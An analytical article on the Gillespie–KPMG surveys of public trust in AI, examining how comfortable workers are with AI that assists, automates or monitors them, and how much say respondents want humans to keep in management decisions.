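# What the Gillespie–KPMG surveys found about human oversight and human-AI collaboration

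## The four surveys and what they measured

The Gillespie–KPMG surveys are four opinion surveys on trust in artificial intelligence (AI). A university team in Australia has run them since 2020 with KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm. Most respondents are comfortable with AI that helps with tasks at work, but far fewer are comfortable with AI that monitors or evaluates employees. Most would let AI contribute to management decisions as long as humans have at least as much say as the AI. Four in five say they would be more willing to trust an AI system if it had safeguards such as human oversight.

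Nicole Gillespie, a professor who studies trust in organisations, has led the surveys with Steve Lockey, first at the University of Queensland and later at the University of Melbourne. The surveys mainly measure public trust in AI generally, but they also cover regulation, knowledge of AI, fear of job losses and, in the latest wave, students' use of AI. Only a handful of questions concern human control, so the findings on it depend heavily on how the team worded each one.

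### The four waves

Lockey, Gillespie and Curtis (2020) surveyed 2,575 Australians between 24 June and 21 July 2020 for the first wave, *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The second wave covered 6,054 people in Australia, the United States, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. The team published it in 2021 and later called it a 2021 study, but they collected all the responses in 2020.

The third survey covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and its report came out in 2023. This survey was the first to go beyond rich western countries, and it grouped Brazil, India, China and South Africa together as the "BICS" countries. The fourth survey, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with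 between 1,001 and 1,098 respondents in each country. The 2025 report drops the BICS label and follows the International Monetary Fund in dividing the countries into 30 advanced and 17 emerging economies.

### How the team found and questioned people

The respondents came from online research panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for a small reward. The team matched its samples to official statistics on age, gender and region. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues also compared their sample with an Australian National University survey from May of that year. In their sample, 43% had downloaded COVIDSafe, the Australian government's contact-tracing app, compared with 44% in the university's survey. The panel was therefore about as willing as other Australians to give data to an app, which matters because the team counts willingness to share data as half of trust.

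The fourth wave's samples matched the population well but not fully. Gillespie and colleagues report that people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries and that respondents in three countries tended to be more urban than the population. They had no reliable location data for two countries.

Gillespie and colleagues report that professional translators put the 2025 survey's questions into each country's language, and separate translators then put them back into English, a standard check for changes in meaning. Respondents could also answer in English.

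The surveys differ in who answered the questions about work. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues broke down comfort with AI at work by age, and their oldest group was 56 to 89, an age range in which many people have retired. For the 2023 report, the team asked its work questions only of people who had ever had a job. The 2025 report has a separate employee sample of 32,352 people, all working full-time or part-time, though 16% were self-employed and another 7% owned a business with staff. The business owners may well think about AI in management from a manager's perspective.

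### Who paid and who controlled the analysis

KPMG helps fund this research and also sells advice on AI. KPMG International, KPMG Australia and the University of Melbourne funded the 2025 survey, partly through a standing "Chair in Trust" partnership between the university and KPMG Australia. Gillespie and colleagues state that the university team conducted the research independently, and that Gillespie and Lockey led the design, data collection, analysis and reporting. An advisory board of academics and industry experts gave feedback.

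The two sides have nonetheless worked closely. James Mabbott, Richard Boele and Rita Fentener van Vlissingen appear as KPMG advisers in the 2020 report and again in the 2025 advisory group. Ali Akbari, another 2020 KPMG adviser, co-wrote the 2023 report with four others. The partners were also open about wanting the research to be useful to business. *Trust issues* (2021), a University of Queensland article, presents the five-country study and a companion report as a practical roadmap for organisations that want to build trust in their AI.

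None of this is a reason to doubt the percentages. KPMG's commercial interest matters more for the choice of survey questions and the advice drawn from the results. The firm sells help with governance, audits and training, so a finding that the public wants them is convenient for it. Respondents were never asked what they would give up in price or speed to get them.

### Four terms, with one example

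Suppose a company is hiring a warehouse supervisor. It has 300 applications and a piece of software that scores them.

*Augmentation* means that AI helps a person do a task or make a decision that remains the person's. For example, software summarises each job application and suggests a reading order, and a manager reads the applications and picks whom to interview.

*Automation* means that AI does a task or makes a decision in place of a person. For example, software rejects and emails every applicant below a cut-off score, and nobody at the company looks at their applications.

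*Human oversight* means that people have the authority and the means to check, correct, override or stop an AI system. For example, a personnel officer might review a sample of hiring software's rejections every Friday, with the power to reinstate candidates and switch the software off. This counts as oversight even if the rejection emails went out days earlier.

*Human in the loop* means that a person takes part in each decision before it takes effect. Every rejection now waits in a queue until the officer approves it.

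Automation and oversight can therefore go together. Having a "human in the loop" guarantees less than it seems to, because the term also covers an officer who approves 280 rejections in ten minutes.

The surveys distinguish these terms less strictly. Lockey and colleagues put five uses of AI under the heading "task automation and augmentation". Four begin with "automating" (marketing, administrative processes, physical tasks and detecting patterns in data), and the fifth is "assisting with queries". Respondents who said they were comfortable with automated administration may or may not have pictured a clerk checking the results. The 2020 wording on oversight is more precise, specifying control by people with the expertise and resources to exercise it. A separate principle gives anyone affected by an AI system a way to challenge the outcome with a human reviewer.

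### Trust, acceptance and comfort

In these surveys, trust means the willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with it. In 2020, respondents rated their willingness on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". In that first wave, 31% of Australians were willing to rely on AI output and 28% were willing to share their data. Gillespie and colleagues distinguish trust from the belief that a system is trustworthy. They note that this belief is usually higher than trust, because a person can think well of a system without risking anything on it.

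People can accept AI without trusting it. When Lockey and colleagues surveyed Australians in 2020, 28% said they tolerated AI, 42% accepted it, 16% approved of it and 7% embraced it. In total, 93% at least tolerated AI, but only about a third were willing to trust it.

The 2025 results show the same gap. Across the 47 countries, 54% of people were wary of trusting AI, meaning unwilling or unsure, and 72% accepted its use. These figures sum to 126%, so at least 26% of respondents were both wary and accepting. Trust and acceptance are still related. In the team's statistical model, an increase of one standard deviation in trust is associated with an increase of about 0.43 standard deviations in acceptance, though the team does not infer a cause.

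Comfort refers to how people feel about a specific use of AI at work, and the 2020 report groups it as low, moderate or high. Its headline figure, that 65–79% of Australians were comfortable with certain uses, includes both moderate and high answers.

A forklift driver at the warehouse could answer differently on each measure. She might accept that her employer uses hiring software and feel comfortable with it sorting applications, but still refuse to give it her own work history when she applies for the supervisor's job. She might also be very uncomfortable with software that rates her driving. She can hold all these views consistently, so nobody can combine the answers into one score for how much human control people want.

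### Which wave asked what

In the *comfort question*, respondents say how comfortable they are with each of a list of workplace uses of AI. In the *weighting question*, they choose the most acceptable split between humans and AI in management decisions, from 100% human to 100% AI. The third kind of question concerns oversight as a condition of trust. Some of these questions have respondents rate the importance of oversight as a principle, and others present it as an *assurance mechanism*, a practice that signals that an organisation uses AI responsibly.

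| Wave and year of data | Comfort question | Weighting question | Human oversight and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2020 | Yes, nine uses | No | Rated as a principle |
| Five countries, 2020 | Yes | No | Rated as a principle |
| 17 countries, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Rated as a principle |
| 47 countries, 2024–25 | No results reported | Yes | Listed as an assurance mechanism |

The comfort question was first asked in the first wave, about nine uses, and the list later grew to fifteen. It seems to have been dropped after that. None of the 60 figures in the 2025 report shows comfort with AI at work, and the closest measure is employees' trust in AI at work. Every comfort result therefore dates from before ChatGPT, when few respondents had used anything like the systems now common in offices. The 2025 report still includes the weighting question, in the part about employees.

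The wording on safeguards also changed. In 2020 Lockey and colleagues asked people whether they would be more willing to *use* an AI system given any of five mechanisms, such as an ethics certificate or regular independent reviews. They asked about human oversight separately, as one of eight principles that might be important for trust. By 2025 oversight was on the list of mechanisms, and the question concerned willingness to *trust*. Four in five people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system that had such safeguards. A rise or fall between the 2020 and 2025 results would therefore be hard to interpret.

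### Why the waves are hard to compare

The surveys give each country about equal weight whatever its population, so Latvia counts about as much as India, and the mix of countries affects every overall figure. In the 2025 data, 80% of people in the 17 emerging economies and 58% in the 30 advanced ones use AI regularly. Averaging these figures by number of countries gives 66%, which matches the overall figure Gillespie and colleagues report. Only four of the 17 countries in the 2022 data were emerging economies, so an overall percentage could differ between the two reports even if no one's views had changed.

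For this reason the team compares 2022 with 2024 only in the 17 countries that took part both times, and only on questions it asked in the same way. In those countries, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. The headline figure for employees across all 47 countries is 58%, and comparing that with the earlier 54% would wrongly suggest almost no change. The headline figure counts regular use, while the 17-country figure apparently uses a looser definition, so the difference between 58% and 67% probably reflects both the countries and the definition.

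Even the matched comparison has limits. The team surveyed different people each time, so the comparison can show how views changed across a population but not how any individual's views changed. The team also switched from Qualtrics panels for the 2023 report to Dynata panels for the 2025 one, and the two companies' panels may not contain the same sort of people.

The uses of AI covered by the surveys also changed. The 2020 trust questions covered AI in general and its use in healthcare, policing, human resources and financial investment. For its questions about AI in society, the 2025 survey randomly assigned each person to generative AI, healthcare AI, human resources AI or AI in general. People's answers depend on the application. In 2020, 39% of Australians were unwilling to trust AI systems in general, while 46% were unwilling to trust the specific applications. Replacing policing with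 generative AI could therefore change the average even if attitudes stayed the same.

With about 1,000 people per country, a random sample would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, but the team recruited from online panels instead of sampling at random. People who never go online could not take part, and those who join survey panels are comfortable answering questions on a screen. The team matched its samples on age, gender and region, but not on education. In 2025, 51% of respondents had been to university, far above the share of adults in India or South Africa, and university-educated people report trusting AI more and using it more.

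The high levels of trust in emerging economies may partly reflect who took the survey. Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between the two groups of countries held when they controlled for age and education, which suggests that education does not fully explain it. But statistical controls can only adjust for differences among respondents, and they cannot account for people the survey did not reach, such as a farm worker in Bihar without an internet connection.

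## Comfort with AI that assists workers, automates tasks or monitors staff

In 2022, about two thirds of respondents were comfortable with AI that helps employees do their tasks, and almost as many were comfortable with AI that automates administration. Only 41% were comfortable with AI that monitors employees. The table shows these and four other uses from the list of fifteen.

| Use of AI at work (17 countries, 2022) | Comfortable | What the AI deals with |
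|---|---|---|
| Monitoring organisational security | 67% | Threats to the organisation |
| Helping employees perform tasks | 65% | Tasks |
| Automating administration | 63% | Tasks |
| Informing organisational decisions | 50% | Decisions |
| Recruitment | 48% | Job applicants |
| Evaluating performance | 47% | Employees |
| Monitoring employees | 41% | Employees |

The remaining respondents were neutral or uncomfortable. For monitoring employees, 36% were uncomfortable, which leaves about 23% neutral.

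In their summary of the 2023 report, Lockey and colleagues write that 55% of people are comfortable with AI at work "as long as it is not used for human resource and people management purposes". That condition is misleading because 55% is the figure for the whole list, including recruitment and monitoring. The seven uses in the table average 54%, or 61% without recruitment, evaluation and employee monitoring. People are therefore somewhat more comfortable with the uses the summary describes than the 55% figure suggests.

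### What divides the uses

Respondents were not consistently more comfortable with AI that assists people than with AI that takes over their tasks. Comfort with AI helping employees is only two points higher than comfort with it automating administration. Using AI to inform organisational decisions is also augmentation, but comfort with it is 13 points lower than with automating administration.

In the University of Queensland's *Most Australians don’t trust AI in the workplace* (2023), Gillespie said Australians were more open to AI that automates tasks or helps employees with their work, but particularly uncomfortable with AI that monitors, evaluates or recruits employees.

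The near-tie between assistance and automation is weak evidence about whether people mind automation itself, because none of these seven uses pairs an assisted and an automated version of the same task. Administration is also an easy case, because few people would miss filling in forms. A payroll clerk whose whole job is administration might answer differently from an engineer who does an hour of it a week. To isolate the effect of automation, the team would have to describe one task both ways, for example software that drafts a rota for a manager and software that issues the rota itself.

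The largest drop in comfort in the table, 13 points, is between automating administration and informing organisational decisions, which need not concern any individual employee. Comfort was only two or three points lower again for recruitment and performance evaluation. Respondents seem to have been wary of AI in decisions generally, and only slightly warier when the decision was about a person. Comfort with employee monitoring was another six points below evaluation.

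The clearest contrast is between the two kinds of monitoring, which are 26 points apart. Suppose the warehouse from the earlier example runs two programs that compare records with a normal pattern and flag the exceptions. A login program checks sign-in records and alerts the IT manager when somebody connects from an unfamiliar country. A scanner program checks records from the staff's handheld scanners and alerts the shift manager when somebody picks items more slowly than usual. If 100 warehouse staff answered as the respondents did, 67 would be comfortable with the login program and 41 with the scanner program, so at least 26 would be comfortable with the login program but not the scanner program.

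The results give only levels of comfort and no reasons, so any explanation is an inference. A likely one is that the login program protects staff as well as the company, and the person it catches is probably a stranger, whereas a picker can lose shifts because of the scanner program.

The two uses also overlap more in practice than in the questionnaire. Security software often monitors employees, for instance by flagging a salesman who copies the customer list the week before he resigns, and his employer could truthfully call that organisational security. An employer should not take the 67% as consent to every kind of employee monitoring labelled as security.

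### How much discomfort there was

Employee monitoring was the least popular use in the table, but more people were comfortable with it than uncomfortable. The 36% who were uncomfortable are too few to justify the word "resistance", and the other 64% were comfortable or neutral. The results show that the public accepts some uses easily and is split over others.

But that average covers very different countries. Lockey and colleagues found that people in western countries were more wary of AI than people in Brazil, India, China and South Africa. Because each country has equal weight, these four can change the average considerably. For illustration, if 60% of people in those four countries were comfortable with employee monitoring, the average for the other thirteen would be about 35%. In much of the West, comfortable people might then not outnumber uncomfortable ones.

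Fewer than half of Australians were comfortable with AI at work, and only 40% trusted its use there. Gillespie placed them among the least comfortable of the 17 nations. An employer who relied on the international average would probably overestimate how comfortable Australian staff are with AI.

### Managers and manual workers

Among managers, 71% were comfortable with AI at work, compared with 45% of manual workers. In the 2023 report, the team points out that managers drive the adoption of AI. A manager who consults mainly other managers before buying monitoring software may hear few objections, although the workers it will monitor feel differently.

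Part of the gap may exist because a manager asked about AI that evaluates performance can imagine receiving the scores, while a forklift driver probably imagines being scored. Managers may also be more comfortable because AI seems to have been more useful to them. In the 2025 data, Gillespie and colleagues found that 75% of managers said AI had made work more efficient, against 55–67% in other occupations. For revenue-generating activity, the figures were 59% and 40–43%.

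Younger people and university graduates were also more positive about AI in the 2022 survey. In Australia, 42% of adults from Generation X or younger trusted AI, compared with 25% of older people, and 42% of graduates trusted it, compared with 27% of non-graduates. These figures measure trust in AI generally, not comfort with it at work. The gaps can't be added together because the groups overlap, since managers are more likely than manual workers to have degrees. In its 2025 report, the team found no gender differences in attitudes to AI at work.

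### Has comfort changed?

In the 2021 report on five western countries, comfort with automation and augmentation was 70–76%. The 2022 figures are 65% for helping employees and 63% for automating administration. A reader comparing the two reports might conclude that comfort had fallen by as much as 13 points.

Comfort probably did not fall. The 2020 Australian figures counted moderate comfort as comfort, and the five-country study, which used data from the same year, very likely did too. The 2023 report has a separate neutral category. Counting neutral answers as comfortable would raise its figure for employee monitoring from 41% to 64%, so the change of categories alone could easily produce a 13-point gap.

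The other evidence also suggests that comfort at work did not fall. Lockey and colleagues compared the five countries across the two waves and found that trust in AI had risen in each. Their summary of the changes mentions no drop in comfort at work. The countries added in 2022 included the more enthusiastic BICS group, which should also have raised that year's figures.

The 2025 report has no results on comfort, so the surveys don't show how it changed after 2022. Employees' trust in AI for work purposes fell from an average of 4.5 to 4.3 on a seven-point scale in the 17 countries that took part both times. Gillespie and colleagues consider the decline meaningful in ten of those countries. The share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 77% to 56% in Brazil and from 43% to 27% in Japan.

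The team thinks trust fell because people had by then used generative AI and seen it make mistakes, and calls the fall a healthy adjustment. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns whether employees rely on AI output. A person can trust a chatbot's answers less without changing her mind about software that times her breaks, so the fall in trust is weak evidence about comfort with monitoring.

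### What employees report about surveillance

By the 2024–25 wave, many more respondents had experience of AI at work. The team asked employees in organisations that use AI how it had affected their workplace, including "monitoring and surveillance of employees". Of these employees, 42% reported an increase, 45% no effect and 13% a reduction.

The 42% who reported more surveillance include everyone who answered from "slightly increased" to "greatly increased", so some noticed only a small change. The figure leaves out employees whose organisations do not use AI. Since 77% of employees said their organisation used AI, the 42% amounts to roughly a third of all employees in the sample.

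Employees also can't always tell whether AI is monitoring them. The 42% figure could be too low because some will not know that software is reading their messages, or too high because others may mistake an ordinary time clock for AI. Business owners who report more monitoring may be describing systems they installed themselves.

The answer also doesn't show how employees felt about the surveillance. More of these employees said that AI had reduced stress and pressure at work (36%) than said it had increased them (26%), but the 2025 report does not compare those who reported more surveillance with those who did not. If stress were concentrated among the people who felt more closely watched, that would be a reason for concern, and the overall percentages would not show it.

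### Monitoring as a sign of distrust

Gillespie and colleagues argue that the increase in monitoring could damage trust at work. When a company installs software that tracks its staff, they may conclude that management expects them to slack or cheat, and trust management less in return. The harm depends on staff drawing that conclusion, and they have no reason to if they see the software as a safety measure or a legal requirement.

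The team writes that monitoring is necessary and useful in some workplaces for ensuring safe conduct and compliance with the law. For example, a sensor might record when a forklift speeds past people on foot. The driver may not like it, but she can see that it protects her colleagues. The team also notes that a fifth of employees say AI has reduced privacy and compliance risks, and suggests that one reason may be AI monitoring of cybersecurity threats and of employees' compliance.

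The survey does not test either half of this argument, though both are reasonable. The trust questions in the 2025 report concern AI, and the published results do not link more monitoring to less trust in an employer. The distrust argument rests on earlier research. Even a strong correlation between monitoring and distrust would not show which causes the other, because a company whose managers already distrust the staff is more likely to buy tracking software.

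There is also some tension with the rest of the 2025 report. More than half of employees who use AI said they had hidden their use of it or presented its output as their own, and the team wants organisations to govern everyday AI use more closely. An employer could read that as a reason to install more tracking software, but the team instead recommends making employees feel safe enough to say openly when and how they use AI. That advice fits the worry about distrust, though it depends on employees believing that honesty will not be held against them.

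### What other surveys add

Europeans showed a similar mixture of approval and caution in Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), a survey for the European Commission. Of the 26,415 people interviewed across the European Union in April and May 2024, 62% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively and 32% negatively. But 72% supported rules to limit the automated monitoring of employees.

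People can be comfortable with monitoring and still want limits on it. A forklift driver could be comfortable with a speed sensor but want a law against software that counts her trips to the toilet. The 72% support for limits in Eurobarometer is therefore compatible with the 41% comfortable with employee monitoring in the Gillespie survey. Together, the figures suggest that many people would accept monitoring within bounds, which fits the Gillespie team's exception for monitoring with a clear safety or legal purpose.

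However, Europeans supported the limit on monitoring least of the five proposed rules in the published summary. Protecting workers' privacy had 82% support, involving workers in the design and adoption of technology had 77%, and transparency in the management of staff had 75%. Every rule had the support of about three quarters of the public or more, so much of that support may reflect a general liking for workplace protections.

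The fifth rule, a ban on fully automated decisions, had 74% support. Yet the European Commission's press release on the same survey, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reported that a majority supported using robots and AI to make decisions at work. Both results make sense if people want AI to contribute to a decision while a person makes the final call. They also match the drop in the Gillespie results between routine tasks and decisions.

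In 2024 and 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, surveyed representative samples of the working-age population in every EU member state. The survey, called AIM-WORK, covered digital monitoring and algorithmic management, which means using software to do parts of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks or rating performance. According to the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025), workers described largely positive experiences of AI, but monitoring and management technologies could increase stress.

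This supports the distinction respondents drew in 2022 between AI that helps workers and technology that monitors them. It gives less support to the claim about distrust, because monitoring can be stressful even when staff think well of their managers, if it speeds up the work or makes no allowance for a bad day. AIM-WORK also covers digital monitoring in general, so the stress may have little to do with AI.

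Researchers at the Joint Research Centre argue that the policy debate about platform work, such as food delivery through an app, should extend to people in regular jobs whose employers now manage them in a similar way. For those workers, whether monitoring seems fair may depend heavily on what the employer does with the data. The comfort question did not cover this, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether "monitoring employees" meant, for example, a monthly safety report or an automatic warning letter.

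AIM-WORK also gives a reason to treat the 42% with caution. It found that 30% of EU workers use AI tools at work, while in the Gillespie survey 49% of employees in advanced economies used AI at work at least every few months. Differences in the countries and questions may explain much of the gap. But if the Gillespie team's online panels contain too many people in highly computerised jobs, they probably also contain too many people whose employers can monitor them by computer.

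## How much say people want humans to keep in management decisions

In the 2024–25 wave, 88% of employees wanted humans to have at least half the say in management decisions, though only 14% wanted humans to have all of it. Respondents were also less comfortable with AI in decisions than in routine tasks, but comfort ratings don't measure how much of a decision people would hand over.

Gillespie and colleagues describe the decisions as covering work and resource allocation, hiring, promotions and pay rises. The question printed beside the results, with its five possible splits, mentions only "managerial decision-making activities", so it is unclear whether every respondent had that list in mind. Someone thinking about next week's rota might give AI more say than someone thinking about their own pay.

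### Where the question came from

The team adapted the question from an experimental paper about managers. In *Human-machine collaboration in managerial decision making*, Haesevoets, De Cremer and colleagues (2021) ran five studies with a total of 1,025 participants to find out how much weight managers would give a machine in decisions. Managers did not want to exclude machines. They accepted an arrangement more readily as the human share grew, up to about 70% human and 30% machine, and beyond that point a larger human share made little difference. Preferences varied, and the researchers sorted managers into classes ranging from those who wanted complete human control to those who would give machines more say than humans.

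The five-option version cannot show that levelling off, because respondents pick one split and don't rate the others. Someone who picks 75% human might be almost as happy with 100%, or might strongly object to it. Haesevoets and colleagues also asked managers about sharing their own power, whereas most employees in the Gillespie surveys don't make management decisions but are subject to them.

*Trust and AI weight* (Wen, Wang and Chen, 2025) built on the same paper with two surveys of business students in southern China, more than half of them managers. In one, 111 students imagined hiring staff alongside an AI colleague and used a slider from 0 to 100% to set the AI's weight in the decision. The average was 42%. In the other, 210 students did the same for performance evaluation, and the average was 49%.

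Wen and colleagues also defined the weights for their students. The manager and the AI each score the applicants, and the company multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. In their example, the weights are 50% each. The manager gives applicant A 80 points and applicant B 90, the AI gives A 90 and B 80, and both applicants end up with 85.

That is a much clearer definition than the Gillespie respondents had, but the example has two drawbacks. The students saw only an even split before they set the slider, which may have drawn their answers towards 50%. The example also ends in a tie, so somebody would still have to decide which applicant gets the job.

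### What people chose

The table gives the results for both waves and splits the earlier one into the BICS countries and the other thirteen.

| Split between humans and AI | 17 countries, 2022 | BICS countries, 2022 | Other 13 countries, 2022 | 47 countries, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% human | 8% | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| 75% human, 25% AI | 45% | 33% | 49% | 45% |
| 50% human, 50% AI | 35% | 44% | 32% | 29% |
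| 25% human, 75% AI | 11% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 100% AI | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| *Average human share (calculated)* | *62%* | *54%* | *64%* | *65%* |

The last row is a calculation from the published percentages and not one of the team's own results. It multiplies the human share in each option by the proportion of people who chose that option, then adds the products. For 2024–25 the steps are:

- 100 × 0.14 = 14
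- 75 × 0.45 = 33.75
- 50 × 0.29 = 14.5
- 25 × 0.10 = 2.5
- 0 × 0.02 = 0

The total is 64.75, or about 65%. The same steps give 62 for the 17 countries in 2022 (8 + 33.75 + 17.5 + 2.75 + 0), 54.25 for the BICS countries (3 + 24.75 + 22 + 4.5 + 0), and 64 for the rest (9 + 36.75 + 16 + 2.25 + 0).

For convenience, averaging the answers treats the five options as points on a scale. Respondents could not choose 65%, and someone who ticked 75% might have meant anything from "mostly human" to "human, with a bit of help". The averages are useful for comparing groups, but they are too imprecise to give an employer an exact split between humans and AI.

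The gap between the BICS countries and the others is the largest in the table. An even split was the most popular choice in the BICS countries, and a fifth of people there wanted AI to have the larger share, twice the proportion elsewhere. Greater trust in AI probably explains part of the difference. Among the students Wen and colleagues surveyed, those who trusted AI more gave it more weight, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.56. Those students preferred a human share of 58% for hiring and 51% for performance, which is close to the BICS average, although the 50/50 example may have influenced their answers.

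People's opinions of their human managers could affect their answers as much as their trust in AI does. An employee who thinks her boss promotes his friends has a good reason to choose 50% AI even if she has little trust in the software. The answers therefore don't show whether people are confident in AI or disappointed with their managers.

### The rise in human-only answers

The share of respondents who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 8% to 14%. The share choosing 75% human did not change, while the share choosing an even split fell by six points. A speculative explanation is that people wanted some control back because employees' trust in AI at work fell over the same period.

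The two percentages come from different sets of countries, though, as 30 of the 47 countries in the 2024–25 survey were new. The larger share of emerging economies should, if anything, have lowered the figure slightly, so it does not obviously explain the rise. If the 17 emerging economies had answered in 2024–25 as the BICS countries did in 2022, and the 30 advanced economies as the other 13 countries did, only about 7% would have chosen humans alone.

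But that estimate assumes that the new countries resemble the old ones, which they may not. The four BICS countries are weak evidence of what employees in Egypt or Argentina want. The two waves also differed in who answered the work questions and which company supplied the panels. Any difference in how the surveys introduced "managerial decision-making" would matter too, since a respondent thinking of hiring and pay is likely to want more human control than one thinking of schedules. Calling this a trend would require comparing the 17 original countries using identical wording.

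### Do people prefer AI involvement to humans alone?

According to the news site Public Spectrum, Gillespie concluded from the 2022 results that Australians preferred AI involvement in management decisions to humans deciding alone, provided that humans kept control. The 2025 report draws much the same conclusion for all 47 countries, under a heading about AI involvement "with human oversight".

Employees seem to prefer some AI involvement in management decisions, since three times as many chose 75% human as chose 100% human. The 86% who chose a split that included AI is weaker evidence, because four of the five options included AI and random answers would have produced 80%.

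Survey respondents also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, especially when they are in a hurry or have no firm view, so the 14% may underestimate how many people would be content with humans alone. Some of those who chose an even split may also have been undecided. But this tendency cannot explain why far more people wanted a human majority (59%) than an AI majority (12%). The finding that few people want AI to dominate is therefore the question's most reliable result. The small share who chose AI alone (2%) is consistent with the broad European support for banning fully automated decisions.

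Respondents also weren't told how good the AI was, so they had to rely on their general impression of AI in late 2024. They couldn't know whether it predicted a new supervisor's performance better or worse than a manager does. Someone who wanted 75% human control over a mediocre program might accept less if the program had been shown to work well.

### What "75% human" could mean

The conclusion about human oversight is harder to defend, because none of the five options mentions any power to correct or overrule the AI.

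Suppose the warehouse has to promote either Amira or Ben to team leader. The manager gives Amira 70 points and Ben 60. The software gives Amira 50 and Ben 90, mainly because Ben picks items faster. The company has promised its staff that promotions will be 75% human.

If the company uses a weighted score like the one Wen and colleagues described, Amira gets 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 = 65 points and Ben gets 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5. Ben is promoted even though the manager rated Amira higher and the manager's rating makes up three quarters of the weight.

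The company could keep its promise with a veto instead. The software recommends Ben, the manager reads the recommendation, disagrees and promotes Amira.

Or it could divide the work into four steps and give the manager the last three. In the first step, the software removes everyone below a certain picking speed. Amira falls below it, so the manager carefully interviews the remaining candidates but never sees her name.

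A respondent who chose 75% could have pictured any of these, and only the veto gives a person the final say. Conversely, a manager who reads and signs the software's finished recommendation might call the process 25% human, even though he can refuse to sign. The question therefore measures how much influence people want humans to have, not whether they want humans to have the final say.

Engineers have an older scale that shows more clearly who makes the decision. *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, a paper on dividing tasks between workers and robots, describes ten levels of automation. At level 1 a human decides alone. At levels 2 to 4 automation supports a human decision, at levels 5 to 9 the decision is automated but people can influence it or receive information about it, and at level 10 the machine decides alone. Respondents choosing between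 levels 4 and 5 would have to think about whose decision it is, unlike respondents choosing between 75% and 50%.

### Who should make the final decision

People express much firmer views when asked directly about final decisions. In December 2022, within months of the second-last Gillespie wave, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 11,004 US adults about AI in hiring. Its report, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (2023), found that 71% opposed letting AI make a final hiring decision and 7% favoured it. Opinion was far more divided on using AI to review applications, which 41% opposed and 28% favoured.

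Those answers are now four years old and come from one country, but they still show how much the wording matters. In the Gillespie survey of the same year, only 8% of respondents across 17 countries wanted humans to decide alone. Pew's respondents may have held quite similar opinions. A person can want software to sort the applications, count that as a quarter of the decision, and firmly oppose letting it choose the new employee. The 8% figure therefore doesn't necessarily show a relaxed attitude to AI in hiring.

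Danes made the same distinction in a survey about public services. *Hvordan stiller danskerne sig til kunstig intelligens i mødet med den offentlige*, from the University of Southern Denmark, found that they agreed AI can be more competent than humans at some tasks, such as issuing speeding tickets or keeping track of new medical treatments, but still thought a human should make the final decision. This is relevant to the missing information about accuracy because it suggests that better software alone would not persuade people to give up the human's final say.

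Haesevoets and colleagues later studied both how much weight people in the UK want AI to have in decisions and what role they want it to play. In the three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (2024), respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. They also preferred AI to give these people input and advice rather than make decisions by itself. The finding about advice is closer to oversight, but the Gillespie surveys have an equivalent only for the finding about weight.

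The Danish and British findings may not apply to decisions such as promotions, because they concern citizens' views of public policy decisions rather than employees' views of their employer's decisions. The results on seniority also seem mixed. *Views about ChatGPT* (2024), a study of attitudes to generative AI, found that ordinary employees tended to support both the view that humans need only make the final decisions and the view that AI makes decisions on management and other tasks. Top managers were more cautious, which the study attributes to their broader knowledge of the business. Among the business students Wen and colleagues surveyed, however, managers gave AI more weight than other employees did. The effect of seniority may depend on whether people are thinking about sharing a decision or losing it.

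### Algorithms that people can adjust

Experiments can also test whether having the last word matters, because researchers can change who has it and keep everything else the same. The best-known is Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants forecast students' test scores and chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts, knowing that the model was imperfect. They were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly, and allowing larger adjustments made little further difference.

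Having some control seems to have mattered more to participants than having a lot, which complicates measuring human control in percentages. A participant who could move a forecast by only a few points had very little influence over the result, perhaps 5% on the scale of the weighting question, but that was enough to change whether she would use the model.

People can also exercise control at different moments. In an experiment on predicting applicants' first-year grades, Neumann (2020) separated choosing the weights in a prediction rule from adjusting the predictions afterwards. The Gillespie question resembles choosing the weights. Human oversight, as most people would understand it, is closer to adjusting the predictions, because the overseer has seen the result and thinks it is wrong.

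More recently, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) studied how people weigh control against financial return. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* reports three experiments with 841 people in total. In the first, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and chose between an algorithm and a human expert. Each adviser either left the final decision to the investor or invested the money automatically, and offered an estimated return of either 3% or 21%. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

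The average was 3.75, just on the human side of the midpoint, but the difference was not statistically significant. When people had the same kinds of information about both advisers, they showed no clear preference for the human. Across the three experiments, which covered dating as well as money, both control and the size of the benefit affected people's choices, and how much each mattered depended on the setting.

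Schaap and colleagues argue that some earlier studies favoured the human by giving too little information about how well the algorithm performed. The weighting question also gives too little. Employees may prefer a human majority partly because they doubt the software's quality, and that preference could weaken if they saw good evidence that it worked. The Danish answers suggest it would not disappear.

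These experiments provide limited evidence about promotions. The investor who kept the final say was protecting her own money, and the forecasters in Dietvorst's experiment were adjusting their own forecasts. When the warehouse promotes a team leader, the manager, not Amira, can override the software. Her reasons for wanting a human to decide depend on whether she expects the manager to use that power in her favour, or at least fairly.
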